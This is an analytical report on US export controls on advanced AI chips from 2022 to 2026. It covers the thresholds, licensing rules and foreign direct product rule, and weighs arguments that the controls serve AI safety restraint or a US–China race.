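# US chip export controls: restraint on AI development or instrument of a race

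## What the export controls cover and how they limit the training of AI models

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports to China of the most powerful computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines used to make them. Such rules, called export controls, forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS has revised the 2022 rules repeatedly, mostly to widen them, and the US government has pressed allied governments to adopt similar ones.

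Governments have used export controls for decades to slow the spread of weapons. The chip rules restrict hardware that every developer of a large AI model needs, so they can affect who trains frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. American officials gave more than one reason for wanting that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which established the rules, said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, opens with his remark.

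A government could adopt the same export rule to keep computing power from a weapons programme or to stay ahead of a competitor. The two aims have different implications for whether American companies should also face limits and whether China could ever do anything to regain access. Much of the dispute about the controls concerns those two questions.

### Why governments can control chips

Chips are easier to control than training methods or finished models because they are physical goods, and training a large model takes a great many of them. A better training method can spread through a paper or an engineer who changes jobs, and a finished model is a file that can be copied.

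Training a model means passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs) have displaced ordinary processors in AI because they carry out many such multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. People in the field call the computing power used to train or run a model "compute" and measure it in operations or numbers of chips.

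According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, three properties make compute practical to regulate. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply it. Regulators can count it, and the number of operations in a training run roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. The third property is the weakest because better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that made sense one year can mean little a few years later.

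Exclusion works only if a buyer who meets a refusal has nowhere else to go. For advanced chips this is close to true, because very few companies can do each step. In its guide CSIS lists the main ones:

- Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom in the United States, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, are the leading producers of advanced semiconductors.
- Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply the software with which engineers design chips.
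- ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply lithography equipment, which prints circuits on silicon, and Lam Research and Applied Materials supply other process tools.
- KLA, another American company, makes inspection equipment, and Cymer, also American, makes light sources for lithography.

Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip sits idle when data reach it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. These deliver about 3,350 gigabytes per second, compared with about 25 for traditional memory. In 2023, SK Hynix had 53 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, Samsung had 38 per cent and Micron had 9 per cent.

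The United States exploits this concentration with three layers of controls. The first keeps finished chips from Chinese buyers, the second keeps out the software and machines China could use to make its own chips, and the third keeps out the components it could use to build those machines. Without the second and third layers, the first would mostly create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers.

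The limits that export controls place on AI training are not permanent. Ansari argues that the control of supply by so few companies is already ending, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain once banned exports of textile machinery but failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe.

### How many chips a training run needs

Some arithmetic gives a sense of the quantities. Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches a published estimate for one model of 2025, and suppose that the developer owns Nvidia H100 chips, a type that went on sale in 2022. The number of chips follows from

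chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No data centre reaches that peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes 40 per cent of it. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so the training run would need roughly 146,000 chips.

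The estimate depends on its assumptions. At 30 per cent utilisation the developer needs 195,000 chips, while training for 200 days instead of 100 halves the original figure to 73,000. Training partly with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast, would also lower it. But the estimate leaves out failed runs, the experiments that precede a large run, and the chips needed to run the model for users once it is on sale. A developer at the frontier therefore needs more than 146,000 chips in practice, and could hardly acquire them unnoticed.

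The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. On the same assumptions, a run of that size takes about 2,900 H100s. Chip controls limit the largest training runs most, and a government that wanted to stop this smaller run would have to prevent much smaller leaks of chips.

### The legal machinery

Congress gave the executive its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), the act authorises control over exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations. The first legal question for any shipment is whether the item is "subject to" those regulations. If it is, they continue to apply while the item is abroad.

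The export controls cover goods, software and technology. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that they did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice.

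#### The list and the thresholds

In October 2022, BIS added two classification numbers for AI to its Commerce Control List. 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Related software and technology also need licences, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by sending a chip's design instead of the chip.

A chip falls into 3A090 according to its performance. The central measure is total processing performance (TPP), for which Del Sozzo and colleagues give the official formula:

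TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The formula includes a factor of two because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Published chip speeds usually count both operations already, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents chipmakers from avoiding the controls just by changing the length of the numbers, since a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both. Where the values differ, BIS uses the highest.

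The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its controlled chips but had slower links, and sold them legally in China. A year later, BIS replaced the link-speed condition with one based on "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without such a test, a manufacturer could divide one chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three of 1,600 and sell them together.

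| Category | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Chips one step below | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre |

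The first two rows date from October 2023 and the third from December 2024. The 2023 revision kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 for chips of any density and added a threshold of 1,600 that applies only together with a density test. CSIS oversimplifies this when it writes that the revision lowered the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

These thresholds allow a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 if its silicon is larger than 750 square millimetres, which keeps its density below 3.2. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, met these conditions. Such a chip performs about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, with everything else in the earlier formula unchanged, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 965,000 chips, compared with 146,000 H100s. Utilisation would probably fall as well, because so many chips are hard to coordinate. The controls therefore make a training run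 of a given size much more expensive and slower to assemble, but the thresholds do not make it impossible for a developer with enough money, electricity and weaker chips.

#### Licences and presumptions

A listed chip can still be exported if BIS grants a licence. For most items in the 2022 rule, officials apply a presumption of denial, rejecting an application unless the applicant overcomes that presumption. Chip factories in China with owners from the United States or certain partner countries instead get a case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the level of the technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans.

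The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to more countries, 43 by CSIS's count, largely to stop chips from reaching China through them. BIS set a presumption of approval for those countries. It kept the presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and extended it to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in any of those places, wherever the chips would be delivered.

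#### End uses, the Entity List and US persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls certain uses as well as listed goods, because an ordinary component can help build a forbidden machine. An exporter needs a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if it knows the item will go into a supercomputer in China or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance (100 quadrillion calculations per second), or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular sale requires a licence, without writing a new rule.

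Exporters need a licence to send specified items to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. Before an organisation is added, BIS must have reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The list is controlled by a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In October 2022 it tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including national supercomputing centres, the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, and the National University of Defense Technology. The university had used American processors in supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons work.

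The controls also require "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China, even when every machine and part involved is foreign. The rule covers logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and beyond, working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. Older controls on US persons generally applied only to someone who knew about a forbidden weapons use, but the new rule applies even to those who cannot tell what the chips are for. BIS argued that such knowledge was hard to obtain because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

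#### The foreign direct product rule

Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, many of them in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods shipped from the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. No American company is a party to the deal, and the chip has never been in America. It is still subject to American law under the rule as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it in 2022, because it meets the rule's conditions on product and destination. It meets the product condition because it reaches the 3A090 threshold and a major component of the plant that made it, such as an etching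 machine, is itself the product of specified American technology. It meets the destination condition because the foundry knows that the chip is going to China. The foundry therefore needs a licence from BIS to send the chip to Shanghai, and officials will presume denial.

Since the 2023 revision, having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore would not help the Shanghai company, because the test also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the company's engineers in Shanghai used American software to design the chips, sending the technology from China to the foundry can also require an American licence.

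A foundry might still claim that it did not know what it was making. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted the burden of proof to foundries in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as an order from a chip designer that BIS has approved. BIS (2026) restated this presumption in a later amendment.

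The rule works because a foundry that ignored it could lose its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. This leverage depends on the concentration of suppliers described above and would weaken if a foundry could equip itself without American technology.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS announced the first controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
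- 17 October 2023: BIS replaced the link-speed condition with the density test and widened the list of countries, with effect from 17 November.
- 4 April 2024: BIS revised and clarified the 2023 rules, as it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024).
- 2 December 2024: BIS brought high-bandwidth memory under control and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, a package that it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).
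- 13 January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights (the internal numbers) of some advanced models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS published the due diligence rule for foundries.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.
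- 29 September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed organisations own at least half, according to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.
- 12 November 2025: following trade talks with China, BIS suspended that extension until 10 November 2026.
- 15 January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips.
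- 9 April 2026: BIS pushed back a deadline of 13 April in the foundry rule.
- 19 November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips in data centres anywhere that rent more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Chip controls beside summits and voluntary codes

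Most other international efforts on AI safety depend on voluntary cooperation. Governments that sign a summit declaration, such as the one made at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, state common concerns but are not obliged to act on them. Companies that join a voluntary code promise to test their models or report incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari points out that this arrangement provides no way to check compliance if a developer stops cooperating. Binding laws have a related weakness. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations relies on figures that developers report themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical way to verify them.

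Unlike a declaration, an export control does not depend on the developer's consent or honesty, because it acts before training begins. But it does not limit what a developer trains, or how carefully, once the developer has obtained its chips legally. Although weaker, a code of practice can address how a developer tests a model, guards it against theft and decides whether to release it. Both are needed because they cover different parts of the problem.

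Scholars of international relations use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them. AI is governed this way, through summits, national safety institutes, EU law, company commitments and American export rules. These institutions can support one another, as when governments agree on a danger at a summit and an export rule keeps chips from those who would ignore the agreement. They can also work against one another, if a government targeted by the export rule loses interest in the summit.

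### Restraint, race instrument and three tests

From here on, "restraint" means a limit on developing or using dangerous AI, whoever the developer is, and "race instrument" means a measure meant to keep one side ahead of its rival in AI. One rule can have features of both, because the first term describes whom a limit covers and the second describes a measure's purpose. For example, a ban on chips for a nuclear weapons laboratory removes a danger and also sets back a competitor.

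The text and operation of the rules are better evidence of which description fits than official statements of purpose, since governments have reasons to present a policy as both safe and advantageous. This report applies three tests of its own to the rules.

The chip controls apply by destination and by the buyer's home country, and they set no limit on what an American developer may buy at home. A rule that restrained AI as such would apply to any training run above a certain size, or to any model with certain abilities, in the United States as well as in China. This difference supports the view that the controls are an instrument of a race, though not decisively. Controls on nuclear materials also treat countries differently, and a rule aimed at those most likely to misuse a technology may still reduce the total danger.

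The second question is what conduct would lift the limit. Under a rule of restraint, a buyer would gain access by showing that it develops AI safely, for example by accepting inspections or outside tests of its models. Under an instrument of a race, the limit would be lifted when the rival no longer threatens the lead, or when the seller gains more from the sale than it loses. The H200 conditions in the Federal Register contain some of each. The buyer must screen its customers, and military users remain excluded. The exporter must also certify that American customers will face no delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer tests or safeguards the models it trains.

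The third is whether other countries can join on equal terms. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security described its chip control as unilateral, and undertook to replace it with a multilateral one if a relevant export control regime adopted the same limits. That would allow other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines to join. The undertaking does not address whether a country targeted by the controls could join too, with the same obligations and the same right to buy. For a system of restraint that includes China, this is the harder condition to meet.

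## The case that the controls are the restraining part of AI governance

Those who regard the chip controls as restraint argue that a limit on a dangerous technology can make the world safer before every country has accepted it on equal terms. They admit that the rules treat China differently, but they think danger falls when few developers can train the most powerful models and governments can supervise those developers.

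### Belfield's non-proliferation argument

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes this case in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which calls the October 2022 controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, and this regime is de facto because no treaty created it. The title refers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

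Belfield's first premise is that the gravest dangers come from the largest training runs. He worries that future frontier models will help malicious people make cyberweapons or biological weapons. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but it can measure compute beforehand.

This premise holds only while more compute keeps producing better models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Such a training run would need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips, 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. (Five gigawatts would power only about 7 million actual H100s, at 700 watts each, so the estimate assumes more efficient chips.) At that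 scale a regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Belfield's second premise is that few companies supply the chips, even fewer than in the nuclear trade. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. All of those companies are in the United States or friendly countries, so a handful of governments can run the regime. They can also leave ordinary trade alone. Belfield and colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

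Belfield then argues that these governments can withhold chips effectively and have a reason to do so. Chips improve so fast that a stockpile is soon out of date, so a developer has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. If a government makes its own developers report and test large models, it does not want those developers to lose business to a country without such rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. A compute haven could not attract that business without chips from the suppliers.

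If all this is right, a few suppliers could confine the most dangerous training runs to countries with safeguards. Belfield says the 2022 controls mainly aimed to limit the chips that adversaries, particularly China, could buy or build, and he does not claim that they confined training in this way. They are a beginning because they gave suppliers a working way to refuse sales, and the suppliers could later tie refusal to safety, as in his proposed Secure Chips Agreement.

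Both the means and the motive are weaker than the argument needs. Ansari, who quotes Belfield's description, points out that the controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect its diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. The motive weakened when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The order, which Belfield could still cite in 2024, required American developers to report very large training runs, and was part of what a compute haven would undercut. Belfield himself attributes the suppliers' present cooperation to their concern about Chinese capabilities and their alliances with the United States, and a supplier could have both motives without caring how anyone trains a model.

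### Chips as uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Another nuclear analogy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Their reasons resemble Belfield's, and they cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests.

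They want much closer monitoring of chips than a licence at the border provides. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could gain an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and would verify the disposal of old chips to prevent secret resale. They propose to judge progress by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown.

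"Superintelligence Strategy" directs these measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For the United States and China it relies on deterrence. It expects that if a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly tampering with the training and then, if necessary, by cyberattacks on power and cooling or even strikes on data centres. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Fear of sabotage can restrain a government that has something to lose, but terrorists are less predictable, so the paper proposes denying them the means. Chip security also helps to keep the standoff stable, because it leaves the decisions to a few states that can be deterred.

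Belfield therefore treats China as the main country outside the regime, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a power that will have advanced chips and ought to guard them. They hope American care in guarding chips would encourage China to track its own, and they note that the United States helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

This reasoning supports tracking chips and stopping smugglers better than it supports refusing to sell to China. By the paper's measure, a smuggled H200 is a failure of chip security, but one in a known Chinese data centre is not. The paper does not draw that conclusion; it rejects the view that chips should go to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, and its example of a violation is a shipment from Singapore to China. But a refusal to sell to China has to rest on another part of its strategy, competitiveness, which treats the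 West's advantage in chips as a strategic asset. That is a race motive, and it is in tension with the paper's claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

The comparison with uranium fits states better than it fits terrorists. A terrorist group could not assemble the 146,000 H100s that a frontier training run needs, with or without export controls. The greater danger is that it obtains a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair chip security with protection of model weights. They think the public release of weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Chip controls cannot stop a developer that bought its chips legally from releasing such weights.

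### A hard rule among soft institutions

A further argument for the controls comes from research on climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Victor and Keohane (2010) observed that "a loosely coupled set of specific regimes", rather than a single one, governed efforts to limit warming. They expected this arrangement to last and thought that attempts to build a comprehensive regime would probably fail. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, they add that such an arrangement may be more flexible and adaptable than an integrated one. One of their examples is that it leaves room for border tax adjustments, which are charges on imports that match the climate costs a country's own producers bear. A government can impose such a charge without waiting for every other government to agree.

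Writers on AI have taken up the idea of a regime complex. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that existing institutions already fitted the description, though at a very early stage. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general supported it. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "less elegant" arrangement of several institutions in several fields. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding this distributed system instead of consolidating it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) was more reserved and concluded that many of the trade-offs depend on how well governments design a central body.

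Supporters of the chip controls can build on this literature. Summits, scientific panels and safety institutes can establish which AI capabilities are dangerous, and an export rule can penalize those who ignore their findings. No higher authority has to oversee both the institutions and the rule. The suppliers can also start before the rest of the world agrees, which matters if dangerous models might arrive before a treaty does.

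Existing cooperation among exporters shows why AI governance seems to need an enforceable component. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, but they rely on transparency and peer pressure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the arrangement as a possible starting point for AI but argues that it would have to become much stronger.

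The combination works only if the hard measure supports the norms that the soft institutions state. Coherence comes first among the six standards that Keohane and Victor set for a regime complex, ahead of effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (the soundness of its knowledge). The border charge is an example of coherence. It falls on emissions, so a foreign steelmaker that pollutes less can pay less, and domestic steelmakers bear a similar cost.

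The chip controls are not linked to the norms of the AI summits. Belfield recounts that at Seoul in 2024, governments planned to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions, and sixteen companies promised to publish policies for handling dangerous abilities. An export rule based on these norms would withhold chips from any developer, wherever it was based, that passed the agreed level without the agreed precautions. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it.

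Refusing to supply chips to laboratories that design nuclear or hypersonic weapons resembles long-standing controls on military technology, and excluding military users from H200 sales has the same purpose. These measures restrain a use of computing power, which supports the case that the controls are a form of restraint. But they cover only some of the training runs that the rules affect, and because China already has nuclear weapons, they slow the improvement of its arsenal rather than prevent a new one.

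*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that the controls belong to a regime complex. It accepts that description for commercial AI, where standards bodies, EU law and company ethics boards overlap, but describes American chip controls and China's campaign for self-sufficiency as "opposed security architectures" with incompatible goals. This goes too far if it means that the two governments share no problems, since neither would gain from a terrorist having a model that can design pathogens. The criticism that the supposed complex lacks coherence is harder to answer, because no authority above the two governments can decide that an export rule has damaged a summit, or stop a state that dislikes one institution from favouring another.

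### Who may develop and how they develop

Both Belfield's argument and the regime-complex argument move from a limit on who can train frontier models to a reduction in danger. A simple calculation shows when that step is sound. Suppose that n developers can train such models and that each has the same independent probability p of causing a disaster in a given period. Then

probability of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

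If ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. Removing five developers, or halving the risk from each of the ten, lowers it to just under 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that limiting the number of developers can reduce risk as much as limiting their conduct, which is the sound core of the non-proliferation view.

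The gain would disappear if limiting the number of developers made the remaining five less careful and doubled the risk from each to 4 per cent, because the total would return to about 18 per cent. The formula also treats developers as independent and equally dangerous. But they copy one another's methods and respond to one another's progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear falling behind a rival could accept even a double-digit risk of losing control. Developers also differ in how careful they are, so removing the five most careful would help much less than removing the five most reckless.

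The American rules do not favour more careful companies. The published conditions for H200 sales would give a Chinese company no credit for opening its data centres to foreign inspectors.

Supporters can answer that a developer's nationality is a workable proxy for how safely it works. Outsiders cannot easily check what a Chinese developer does, whereas American courts and legislators can at least reach American developers. Belfield likewise expresses concern about training in countries where it is more likely to be unsafe or insecure.

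His own account of regulation gives limited support to that substitution. He lists China with the United States, the EU and Britain as places where regulating frontier AI was already government policy in 2024, and adds that China had committed to creating a body to evaluate models. His examples of large importers without effective regulation are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nationality is a better guide to who might use a model against the United States than to who might lose control of one. A regime that sorted countries by their safeguards would press the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to adopt rules and would offer China a way to obtain chips.

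### Fewer developers and later agreement

Supporters also argue that, even if the controls do not govern conduct, they keep the number of capable developers small enough for governments to agree on rules of conduct later. Five developers form 10 pairs whose members have to trust or monitor each other, while ten developers form 45. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, recommend small groups of relevant countries for hard international problems, and commitments that suit the national interests of the countries making them.

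The reply is most convincing when all the remaining developers are under one government, because that government can legislate without needing a treaty. Belfield suggests that it could let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier training run only if the company submits to oversight. The government could then use its control over who develops AI to influence how they develop it. The United States could impose this condition on its own companies without China's agreement, but it has not attached one to domestic chip sales.

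Belfield thinks that an adversary unable to win a race for advanced AI has three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion such as sanctions, cyberattacks or a blockade. The controls could make an agreement with China more likely only if they made it more attractive to China than threatening coercion. Keohane and Victor's condition about national interests applies here. If China can never regain access to chips by accepting limits, it has less reason to accept them. And if it can no longer train frontier models, it has little restraint to offer in exchange for American restraint.

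Belfield lists China's objections to the chip controls as one of three obstacles to its joining an international AI agency, along with the general hostility between China and the United States and American fears of espionage. He expects an agency of American allies without China. The controls may thus make agreement easier by keeping new countries and companies from the frontier, but make it harder to reach one with China, whose participation matters most.

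## The case that the controls are instruments of a race

American officials have repeatedly said that they want the United States to lead in AI, and critics of the chip controls believe them. The same officials have given other reasons that would justify export controls even if there were no race.

### What officials have said the controls are for

The military reasons are clearest in the documents of October 2022. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". BIS pointed to China's rapid progress on exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. In the rule, it also cited the tracking of Chinese citizens, which is a human-rights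 reason.

Three weeks before the controls, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that new technologies should work for democracies and their security. He went further by calling for "as large a lead as possible". CSIS concludes that officials designed the controls to degrade China's AI capabilities over time, not to halt its progress at once.

The Trump administration put the words "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on the plan, picks out its goals of preventing adversaries from using American innovations "to their own ends" and exporting American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

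The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the same two goals when it announced its rule on rented computing power in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the United States "the global leader" in the field and promises to promote American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The short announcement does not mention human rights or how safely anyone trains a model.

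The military aim is met once weapons laboratories cannot get the chips, whatever Chinese hospitals or software companies achieve. If the aim is to lead, however, every Chinese advance is a setback, even a harmless one, and a lead meant to be "as large as possible" has no size at which the aim is met.

In practice, the military aim can justify controls almost as broad as those meant to secure a lead in AI. Officials who believe that any civilian chip will reach the armed forces through China's policy of military-civil fusion have a military reason to refuse every Chinese buyer. The breadth of the rules is therefore poor evidence that their purpose is to lead. The human-rights aim fits the rules least well. Recognising faces takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and other governments also watch their citizens, so a rule against surveillance would have to depend more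 on the user and the application than on the speed of the chip.

The Trump administration's defense of easing the controls in 2025 is better evidence. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that sales would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He wanted to sell some chips for much the same reason Sullivan had wanted to refuse them, to protect American leadership, and neither was proposing a limit on dangerous AI as such.

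### Rules for one side

Critics also contrast the chip rules with federal policy at home. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites American developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that Trump expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. American developers could therefore buy chips and release models without a federal licence.

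A Chinese developer gains no chips by working safely, as the H200 conditions showed. The rules give it reasons to hoard chips, use them more efficiently and find Chinese suppliers, but no reason to be careful. They may even make careful work harder, since testing a model also takes computing power.

This objection is strong against the claim that the controls restrain dangerous AI in general, but weaker against the military justification for them. A model that passed every safety test could still help an army plan an attack, so a government that feared Chinese military power would have no reason to reward safety tests with chips. Defenders of the controls can therefore justify the missing safety conditions by appealing to military rivalry, but then they cannot also present the controls as a reward for responsible development.

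### Race language and regulation at home

The critics' last argument is about how talk of a race affects American law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief treat each month gained as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

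Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites several examples. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance had said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off. OpenAI, in a submission to the government, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

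Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and racing without safeguards improves security overall. He disputes the first assumption with figures from Stanford's AI Index, which show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If a gap keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it halves about every six months, so a lead gained by skipping safety work would soon be worth little. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and figures published in 2025 don't show the size of the gap in late 2026.

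His evidence on the cost of regulation is less direct because much of it comes from environmental law. Studies of pollution rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and some suggest that good rules encourage innovation. Requiring companies to delay a frontier model for a month of testing could have quite different effects in a market where new models come out every few weeks.

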